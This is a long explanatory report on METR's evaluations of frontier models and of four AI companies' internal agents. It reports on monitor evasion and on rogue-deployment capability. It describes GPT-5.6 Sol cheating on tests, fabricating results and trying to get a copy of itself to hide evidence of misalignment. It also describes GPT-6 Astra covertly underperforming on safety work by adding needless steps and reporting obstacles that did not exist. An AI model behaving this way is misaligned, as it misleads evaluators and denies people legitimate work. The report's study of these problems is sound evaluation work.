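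METR accepts that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined its tests of GPT-5, because METR did not take rigorous countermeasures. It argues that faking the results without detection was probably well beyond current models. On its own, this argument is circular, because the main evidence that GPT-5 was too weak to fool METR is a score that a deceptive model would have faked. METR needed evidence from outside the test, and the answer about training compute provided some. If GPT-5 was about as capable as expected from the resources behind it, it was unlikely to be hiding much ability. This answer is therefore one of the most important on the checklist, but METR could only partly verify it.

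### What a written answer can establish

OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed its redactions: further details and specific language about the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

The missing checklist wording matters most of these to an outside reader. The public has only summaries, which contain words such as "drastically" and "no particular reason", and whether an answer is true may depend on OpenAI's exact wording. METR knows the full text and can raise a false answer with OpenAI, but outsiders cannot compare the original with what they learn later.

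Even so, a written answer creates some accountability. Somebody at the company has to look into the question before replying, and staff, a later audit or the company's own research could expose a knowingly false reply. The evaluator could also learn something from a refusal to answer. METR said the background information made it much more confident than it had been in its earlier pre-release evaluations.

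Written assurances like these don't show which weights produced the outputs that METR scored. METR sent requests to OpenAI's servers and received text back. In the test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR received a new checkpoint on 7 November 2025, and four days later OpenAI confirmed that it was the final version. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR's main results come from after that warning. OpenAI behaved well here, but METR depended on the company to find and report the bug.

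Once a model is public, an evaluator can repeat the tasks on the released version. Comparing the two sets of results task by task would be more sensitive than comparing time horizons, because much of the uncertainty in a horizon comes from the choice of tasks, which would be the same for both. A large difference would show that something had changed. The comparison might miss a slightly weaker checkpoint, though, and it can't be used for a model that is never released. Proof would require something like a chip that signs a record of the software loaded on it.

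METR kept using written answers, including an updated set for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. By then METR (2026) was also worried that later models might show fewer signs of misbehaviour because they had become better at evading monitoring. It thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR had already begun to plan assessments of whole companies, a change that its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) credits to the GPT-5 evaluation.

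## METR's pilot with four companies' internal models

METR first assessed whole companies in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used AI. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the results on 19 May 2026 in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR called the exercise a pilot and tentatively planned to repeat it late in the year.

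METR examined what the AI agents working inside each company could do during a fixed month, regardless of what the company planned to release. A pre-release test, by contrast, covers one model at about the time the public gets it. METR was mainly concerned with loss of control. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. To reach that conclusion, METR had to establish how capable the agents were, and much of that evidence is also relevant to their ability to do AI research.

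### What the agents could do

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR ran six benchmarks, four of them its own, and set eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR also used the companies' accounts of how agents worked for them. Some tests ran on public models, so not every example in METR's account describes an unreleased model.

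One of the benchmarks METR cites is MirrorCode, which it built with the research group Epoch AI. An agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. Agents can now finish MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. METR found that agents were similarly strong wherever progress is easy to check, including when they look for security flaws or make code run faster. They did much worse when they needed strategic judgment, stealth or a good model of an opponent.

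According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the best models METR looked at completed almost all of its software tasks, including some that take a professional 10 or 20 hours. But when Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible, it earned nothing in any of four runs.

METR's explanation is that agents are good at hill-climbing, which means making many small attempts, getting quick feedback on each and building on what worked. A lot of AI research is like this. For example, an engineer speeding up a training program gets a new timing after every change. But when a company chooses which of several ideas should get 1,000 GPUs for two weeks, it gets feedback only after spending the money. The pilot suggests that agents in early 2026 could do much of the first kind of work but were poor at the second. This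 inference is loose, because some of METR's evidence of bad judgment comes from agents trying to avoid detection, which researchers rarely have to do.

The high scores also needed checking, because agents often cheated on the hardest tasks. Once METR had made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the scoring in about 80% of attempts.

### Access to the reasoning

All four companies gave METR their models' raw chains of thought and information about the models' architecture. Based on the architectural information, METR concluded that none of the companies' most capable models could do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down. If that is right, a model would have had to work out any elaborate plan to underperform in text that METR could read.

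METR was able to test this partly for itself by measuring how models performed on four benchmarks without reasoning. It found that the most advanced models did rely on written reasoning for hard tasks. In the GPT-5 evaluation, METR had mostly had to rely on what OpenAI told it about such matters. But a model may need very little reasoning to decide to give a wrong answer, so short plans could still go unnoticed.

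The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR had no comparable test for this, and the statement does not rule out accidents like OpenAI's grading of chains of thought.

### The gap between internal and public models

How far the companies' internal models surpass their public ones is central to the case for this kind of access. If there were no gap, METR could have learned most of what it needed about capabilities by testing the public versions. Outsiders have little information with which to measure the gap. METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public. As 80,000 Hours noted, METR did not say whether the pilot included Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model then attracting the most attention.

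METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, before its release. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public, was 5 to 66 hours. Since that range contains the entire Mythos Preview interval, the two estimates are too imprecise to determine how far ahead the newer model was.

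Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or longer. METR thought the suite could still distinguish a *much* more capable model from the best publicly known ones. Testing would therefore probably have revealed a very large gap in capability, but random variation in the results could have hidden a moderate one.

If models' time horizons double every D months and a company uses a model internally for L months before releasing it, the internal model's horizon will be roughly 2^(L/D) times that of the company's latest public model. With the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026, a three-month lag gives a factor of 1.8 and a six-month lag gives 3.2. This assumes steady progress, and real releases are more uneven. At the same rate, horizons would have grown by a factor of about 1.5 in the two months between the end of the assessment and the publication of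 the report, so by the time anyone outside could read METR's findings, the companies may well have been using stronger models than the ones it had tested.

METR's later study of Anthropic, in November, identified three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Including internal models raises the estimated rate of improvement from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. It also makes it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue this.

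### A survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed technical workers about how much AI helps them, which capability tests do not measure. The survey was not part of the pilot and did not sample the four companies' staff. METR (2026) collected usable answers from 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. It found them through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and it paid roughly 70% of participants an average of $200 each.

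Earlier surveys had mostly asked how much faster people worked with AI. METR also asked how much more value they produced, because the two can differ widely. In one of its examples, an academic spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The speed gain for the week is at least 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. But the academic would probably not have built the website without AI, so the week's work may be only slightly more valuable.

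METR asked about value in three ways, including how many months respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The median estimate of the value gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, compared with 3 times for speed. When asked about value with the same wording for each date, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

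METR doubts that the gains are this large. In its early-2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own employees, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may be better calibrated or overcorrecting.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It thought agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one of the seven cases, and suspected that even there the gain was more in quantity than in value.

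The answers are a poor guide to Anthropic or OpenAI, whose staff had better models and different work. METR would like AI companies to run a similar survey, and suggests they prioritise surveying managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work. If companies asked the same questions, self-reports such as the roughly twelvefold productivity gain Anthropic staff reported later in the year would be easier to interpret. Even accurate answers about individuals' productivity would not be enough to work out the research speed-up, which also depends on how the company is organised and what agents contribute on their own.

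### Control over facts and wording

After testing the models and collecting information, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and could have others removed or made anonymous. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. As a courtesy, METR sent them a draft one week before publication and made minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information.

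This gave METR more independence than it had in the gpt-oss review, where OpenAI could approve METR's summary. But a company can still influence an argument by withholding facts. METR promised to mention only redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. METR says companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and it did not flag these individually. Readers can't see all the evidence behind METR's conclusions, so they have to trust its judgment of how much the missing details matter.

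A promise to flag important redactions is still useful. When Anthropic removed material from METR's November study, METR said publicly that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions, so readers of that study know to be careful. For the pilot, METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, no company redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

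Secrecy also limits checking within METR. Under the rules that METR (2026) published during the pilot, only researchers working on a model's evaluation may see its outputs, so fewer colleagues can look at the transcripts and notice a mistake. Everyone at METR refers to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone who also knows what it is. These rules protect the companies' secrets, and METR probably could not get access without similar ones.

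### The need for good relations

METR is unusually open about the concessions it made to keep the companies' cooperation. It wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with them, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. It challenged redactions only when it had relatively strong reasons to, left out some unflattering claims, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

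METR says the unflattering claims it dropped were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Any careful author might cut such claims, but cutting them would bias the report if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard. The report could then be too favorable even if every sentence in it were true, and readers could not detect this without seeing what METR left out.

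Avoiding comparisons has a more practical drawback. METR puts public models from competing companies on a single time-horizon chart that shows which is ahead, but it did not rank the internal models. A government deciding where to focus would want to know whether one company's agents were far more capable than the others', or its safeguards much weaker. But the companies would presumably have been less willing to take part if the report had ranked them.

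This pressure arises mainly because only a handful of companies have the models METR wants to study, and each can refuse to take part next time. As one reader commented under METR's announcement, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Money is a smaller source of pressure because METR relies on donations, although AI companies have given it model access and tokens.

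METR stands by its conclusions, and the content of the report gives that some credibility. The four companies stayed in the project even though it found their internal agents capable of starting rogue deployments, which is bad publicity. The finding was easier to accept because METR reported it about all four companies together. It is unknown whether a company would have stayed if METR had singled it out.

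### Silent exit

A company could leave the pilot for any reason, without public notice, until it approved non-public information for the report. METR called this the silent exit option and said it was one way its need for good relations had shaped the design.

Readers therefore know which four companies finished but not how many started. A developer missing from the report, such as xAI or DeepSeek, may have declined an invitation, never received one, or joined and then left, so readers can infer almost nothing from its absence.

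The option also affects how far the findings apply to the industry as a whole. For example, 100 companies might join such a project, 20 of them with something alarming to hide. If half of those 20 left, along with a tenth of the other 80, then 10 alarming companies and 72 others would remain. The share with an alarming problem would fall from 20% to 12%, even though no company had fixed its problem. If the exits were public, readers would learn that 10 of the 18 companies that left had such a problem, and could respond. These numbers are invented, but whenever companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the remaining group will look better than the original one.

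The selection matters less for the companies that stay, because METR examined their models directly. The option to withdraw affects them through bargaining. Until a company has approved its material, METR knows that pushing too hard over a redaction could lead the company to withdraw, leaving METR with nothing to publish from its work with that company. This can influence METR even if the company never threatens to leave.

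METR could not easily solve the problem by announcing that no company had left, because if it said so after one round and said nothing after the next, people would infer that a company had left. METR's confidentiality rules warn staff of a similar risk, that confirming METR lacks access to one model reveals information about the others. Publishing only the number of companies that joined would show whether any had dropped out, but with so few candidates, journalists might quickly work out which.

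METR had a reason to accept these drawbacks. A company that has never shared such information with an outsider cannot predict what the outsider will find. If withdrawals had been made public, joining would have been riskier than refusing, and some companies might have refused. The pilot had no established template, and METR credits the companies' staff with substantial work on the process.

METR wants regular outside assessment of internal AI use to become standard industry practice, with clearer rules about what companies must disclose. The advocacy newsletter secureainow goes further in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, arguing that Congress should make outside evaluation mandatory. A legal duty would prevent companies from quietly withdrawing and remove much of the bargaining power that option gives them. It might also make companies less forthcoming, and METR would still depend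 on them to identify their most capable internal model.

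## Elicitation and cheating in the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

METR also kept testing individual models before their release. It published summaries of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Both summaries covered the model's ability to do or speed up AI research. OpenAI gave METR good access to Sol, but the model cheated so often that METR could not settle on a score.

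### Access to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR used Sol through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a model. It had access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and Sol's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and told it about incidents Sol had caused inside the company. Updated answers to the questionnaire from the four-company pilot replaced the GPT-5 assurance checklist.

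METR ran Sol on its time-horizon suite in ReAct, a simple harness in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with ReAct. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

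### Three time horizons from the same runs

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. For Sol, it also calculated what would happen under two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the suite's reliable range |

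METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They differ so much because a few long tasks largely determine a strong model's horizon. METR lists 31 of the suite's 228 tasks as taking a person eight hours or longer. When METR left out Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

An invented example shows the effect. A model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the cheating attempts are left out, and 60% if they count as successes. Solving METR's curve for the horizon gives

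h = t · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where t is the length of the task and p is the success rate. With β at 0.86, as in the earlier example, the three rules give horizons of about 6, 11 and 26 hours. Nothing about the model has changed.

None of the rules measures what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure underestimates Sol if it could have solved some of those tasks legitimately. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for finding an answer key, which real research does not have. Leaving the attempts out can inflate the score, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks that it cannot otherwise solve, and then the remaining tasks are the easier ones.

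METR's usual rule is the best of the three for judging AI research, because a false result does not speed up a research team and takes time to find. This is a practical concern with Sol. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that the model sometimes fabricated research results. But 11.3 hours is not a safe lower bound, because any cheating that METR missed counted as success.

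Adjusting for cheating works better when fewer runs involve cheating. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about six after human reviewers disqualified some successes. For Sol, the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest.

METR thinks the harness's prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator could therefore close a loophole, state the rule more clearly and run the task again. This would produce better evidence about that model, but to keep the comparison fair, the evaluator would also have to retest earlier models that took the old version.

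Sol would have been hard to measure even if it hadn't cheated, because the suite has so few very long tasks. For the same reason, METR had been able to give only a loose estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* compares with Sol's results. METR had already more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer that January, from 14 to 31.

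### What METR concluded about Sol

Without a usable time horizon, METR relied on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models in software and research tasks. It did not believe Sol would enable fully automated AI research or reach Critical, the level above High for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

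One public result supports this. Buntz reports that Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, and that its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 88.0. The conclusion is probably right, but METR's own test contributed little to it. An argument from the trend is also weakest when a model has jumped ahead of the trend, which is the case that would matter most. METR needed the other scores to rule that out, and it got them from OpenAI.

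OpenAI's own assessments changed within months. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for self-improvement, the first model at that level that it had released to outside users.

METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* cites an Apollo Research finding that complicates this view. Sol wrote far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. It may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing that it had. The second possibility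 is hard to dismiss because METR had seen Sol reason about the test environment.

### Ten days with Claude Opus 5.5

METR (2026) had API access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose for their lowest level of access. METR wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Capability tests are mainly relevant to the first question. METR did not try to verify whether the model had crossed a particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it made no claims about the model's alignment in its summary.

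METR tested capabilities with five tasks. One, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests conceptual reasoning, which is closer to research judgment than most programming tasks. Another, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers in the original competition cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in two years. Such a task doesn't saturate like a pass-or-fail task, because a better researcher can usually find a further improvement.

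The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR had already used the original speedrun to compare what agents and people achieve for the same money. METR estimated that a 1% improvement took people roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. Six models started from a highly optimised record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise.

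An agent's *expenditure horizon* is METR's term for the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's rate for human work, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4%, far more than any of the agents achieved. The cost of human work is very uncertain, but the comparison shows that an agent can look better or worse than a person depending on the budget. Newer models have improved quickly on this kind of work. thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra's result on OpenAI's in-house NanoGPT test as a huge jump.

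Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that the model was far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and the company describes the outside testing as consistent with this. The outside testing is limited support, because a short capability test cannot directly measure the pace of a whole company. A speed-up smaller than a doubling can also be large, and thezvi recalls that the system card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

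### Ten attempts at a task

How capable a model appears depends partly on how many chances it gets. Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds 10% of the time. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

The 65% figure is relevant when the user can easily recognise a success and the failures do little harm. For example, an engineer who wants a training program to run faster can let an agent try ten changes, time each one and keep the fastest. In such cases, OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. If an attempt costs $20 and 10% of attempts succeed, a success costs $200 on average, which the reader can compare with an engineer's pay.

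But if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded, the figure is misleading. Suppose an agent writes ten research proposals and one is excellent. A manager who can't tell them apart has only a 10% chance of picking the excellent one. Trying all ten may be too expensive. If each required a two-week experiment on 1,000 GPUs, as in the earlier example, all ten would cost $8.4 million.

The calculation also fails if the attempts are not independent. A model with an average success rate of 10% might solve the same tenth of the tasks every time and never solve the rest. Giving it ten attempts at each task would then not raise its score. Real test suites lie between this extreme and full independence, so an evaluator has to run the repeated attempts to find out how much they help.

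More attempts also create more chances to cheat. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a cheat that the evaluator misses, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one.

Scoring a model on the best of several attempts could greatly lengthen its time horizon. METR fits its curve to individual attempts. If it instead counted a task as solved whenever at least one of ten independent attempts succeeded, the model would need only a 6.7% chance of success per attempt to pass half the time. With β at 0.86, the horizon would be about 21 times longer, so a two-hour horizon would become 43 hours. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual increase would be smaller, but even a much smaller one would make two horizons incomparable if they used different numbers of attempts.

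The budget for each attempt matters too. FrontierML, a benchmark from Induction Labs, gives agents 21 long tasks and money to spend on computing and data. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports these scores:

| Model | $10 | $50 | $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | – | 29.6 |

Opus 5.5 gained about three points each time its budget doubled, and the gains had not slowed at $200. Its lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, grew from 20 points to 29, so the budget affected the comparison as well as the scores. OpenAI cites a similar result from cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, and OpenAI advises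 evaluators to describe the score in such cases as a lower bound.

### What a report should state

In guidance published in May 2026, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to begin with the claim they want to support. For a claim about the most a model can do, they should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably be expected to have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test whether safeguards withstand an attack, they should match the attacker's skill and resources.

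The guidance then lists details that a report should include, subject to security and confidentiality. The table compares those that matter most for judging elicitation, plus fine-tuning, with METR's summary for Sol, which METR published a month later.

| Detail | Why a reader needs it | METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and tools | A poor harness can hide an ability | Names ReAct and the guide to Codex; gives no separate Codex result |
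| Budget in tokens, time and money | The score may still be rising when the budget runs out | Not given |
| Number of attempts and how they count | One success in ten differs from ten in ten | Not given |
| Prompt tuning | Little tuning can understate ability, while tuning on the scored tasks can inflate the result | Not described, apart from the effect of prompts on cheating |
| Fine-tuning | Further training can reveal an ability or create one | None described |
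| Model version, reasoning setting and safeguards | Each can change performance | Names two versions but does not match them to the scores; reasoning setting not given |
| Checks for cheating | Shortcuts can inflate the score | Gives examples and three estimates |

METR's summary is strongest on cheating, the issue that affected the result most. A reader cannot tell from it how much effort METR put into eliciting Sol's abilities in particular, or how long METR had for the test. These gaps do not show that METR neglected anything, because its usual procedure, including six runs per task, is public.

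OpenAI's guidance does not mention fine-tuning, which is a significant omission given how much further training raised the biology scores in the gpt-oss experiments. Evaluators can rarely fine-tune closed models themselves, so a report should at least record whether anybody tried it.

### Who should choose the harness

The developer's advice can make a real difference to test results. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks when its harness used compaction, which preserves important information from earlier steps as a run gets longer. An evaluator who left out compaction would underestimate the model. OpenAI now gives evaluators specific advice on how to elicit its models' abilities, and it asks those who measure capability to run at least a baseline in Codex, so that the test includes tools that users have.

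A change of harness can raise a score more than a new model does. According to Buntz, Sol's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 88.8 to 91.9 in "ultra mode", which divides the work among several agents. That gain of 3.1 points is almost four times Sol's improvement over GPT-5.5.

But the developer should not have the only say. It may want a high score for its marketing and a low one on a danger test, and its preferred harness may not suit the evaluator's tasks, as METR found when it tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex. METR also needs to use the same few harnesses for different companies' models, because otherwise it could not tell whether one model was better than another or just had better tools.

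The evaluator should run both its own standard harness and the one the developer recommends, and publish both results. The standard harness is better for comparisons, but in a test of whether a model is dangerous, the higher score matters more, provided the evaluator has removed the cheating. The evaluator should use practice tasks to choose between harnesses, as METR does, because picking the best of several noisy scores on the real test would exaggerate the model's ability.

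The most relevant harness for AI research inside a company may be one that only its staff have. The developer therefore has to disclose its internal tools, or at least say how much they improve performance, and the evaluator decides how to use that information.

### Covert underperformance

A good harness and a large budget help only if the model uses them to do the work. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a report on GPT-6 Astra, a successor to Sol. OpenAI researchers had noticed that Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps to safety work, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. A project on detecting sabotage by models had been stuck for days but progressed quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

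OpenAI tested this with pairs of programming tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a detailed Chinese account of the report, the two versions of each task differed only in the names in the code, the comments and the documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

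Open refusals explain little of the difference. OpenAI removed several kinds of attempt in turn and measured the gap that remained:

| Attempts removed | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also those with a stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those with even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

This suggests that ethical doubts contributed to the poor work, even where Astra never wrote that it would hold back. It is not proof, because the attempts without such doubts may have involved less sensitive tasks, on which Astra would have worked normally anyway.

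OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research as part of a plan. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, and instructions to be careful widened the gap by half. Some of the tasks, such as training another model to evade monitoring, would make a cautious model hesitate. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that an aligned model would tell the user it did not want to help. Nanda's point matters especially for evaluation, because an evaluator can exclude an open refusal but will record covert poor work as a lack of ability.

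A larger token budget would not reveal the gap. Extra tokens help a model that is trying but runs out of them, while a model that is holding back can use them on more unnecessary steps. Even if the extra tokens helped, they could mislead the evaluator. Suppose they raised both results by half, to 15% and 24%. An evaluator who saw only the safety version would see a rise from 10% to 15%, without knowing that the gap had grown from six points to nine. More attempts would not reveal the gap either, because every attempt would use the framing that made Astra hold back. OpenAI found the gap by changing the framing and keeping the technical work the same.

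Tests of AI research ability usually resemble capabilities work, so this effect may not lower their scores much. The risk is greater if a model recognises that a test is checking for dangerous capabilities and treats it as a sensitive safety matter. thezvi suspects that something similar happened in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology tests, where OpenAI saw little progress but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Differences between the tests could also explain the different results.

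Reading Astra's chain of thought would have caught only part of its behaviour. In most of the sessions that first worried OpenAI's researchers, Astra wrote down no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Astra is also better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra followed instructions to change what it wrote in 60.9% of cases when its reasoning was about a thousand tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Raw reasoning like METR received for Sol would therefore be weaker evidence of honest effort if it came from Astra.

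An outside evaluator could run paired tasks like OpenAI's with only API access, but would need much more access to find the cause of a gap. OpenAI traced the gap through Astra's reinforcement learning, where it grew from almost zero to six points. OpenAI also found that one of the graders used in that training sometimes favoured covert underperformance over both an open refusal and full help, but could not establish that this grader caused the gap. This analysis depended on training records and intermediate checkpoints, which METR did not list among the materials it received for Sol.

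## METR's reviews of Anthropic's own findings on automated research

METR ran its own tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but it reviewed Anthropic's existing work when it assessed the company's risk reports, which explain how likely Anthropic thinks its models are to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had run the tests and questioned its staff, and METR had to decide whether the evidence supported the company's conclusion. METR published its review of the automated-research section of the February 2026 report on 8 May, and its review of the same section in the August report on 5 November.

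### Anthropic's argument in February

The February section covered Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models. A model that could do research and development on its own might be dangerous in several fields, including AI, biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* sets out the case, which runs roughly like this:

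1. AI research is the field that Anthropic understands best, so the company uses it as an early proxy for the others. A model that could automate dangerous research elsewhere should show the ability in AI research first.
2. A model that could automate AI research could at least do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, a grade the company calls L4.
3. Opus 4.6 cannot easily do that job.
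4. Opus 4.6 is therefore not close to automating research in any key field, and the risk is very low.

A low score on short research tasks is convincing evidence that a model cannot do a researcher's job, because a model that fails them is unlikely to manage the whole job. Passing them shows little about whether it can, since the job includes a lot that short tasks leave out. By February, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer rule the ability out. The conclusion that the models could not do a researcher's job then rested mainly on a survey of 16 members of Anthropic's staff.

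METR judged the reasoning behind each main claim separately from whether it believed the claim.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to full automation of research in key fields, with AI research as the early proxy | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
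| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident that Opus 4.6 lacks the ability, its reports will have to be more comprehensive | Sufficient | Yes |

METR accepted that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and that the risk was very low, but it doubted that the second claim followed from the first.

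### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic asked its staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered anyone who put the chance at 1% or at 45%. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 30%, Anthropic would have received 16 reassuring answers. METR considered this a significant flaw and suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

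Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But in correspondence with METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be right, but the person's view on the actual threshold is still unknown. In its original review, METR listed as a significant issue that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

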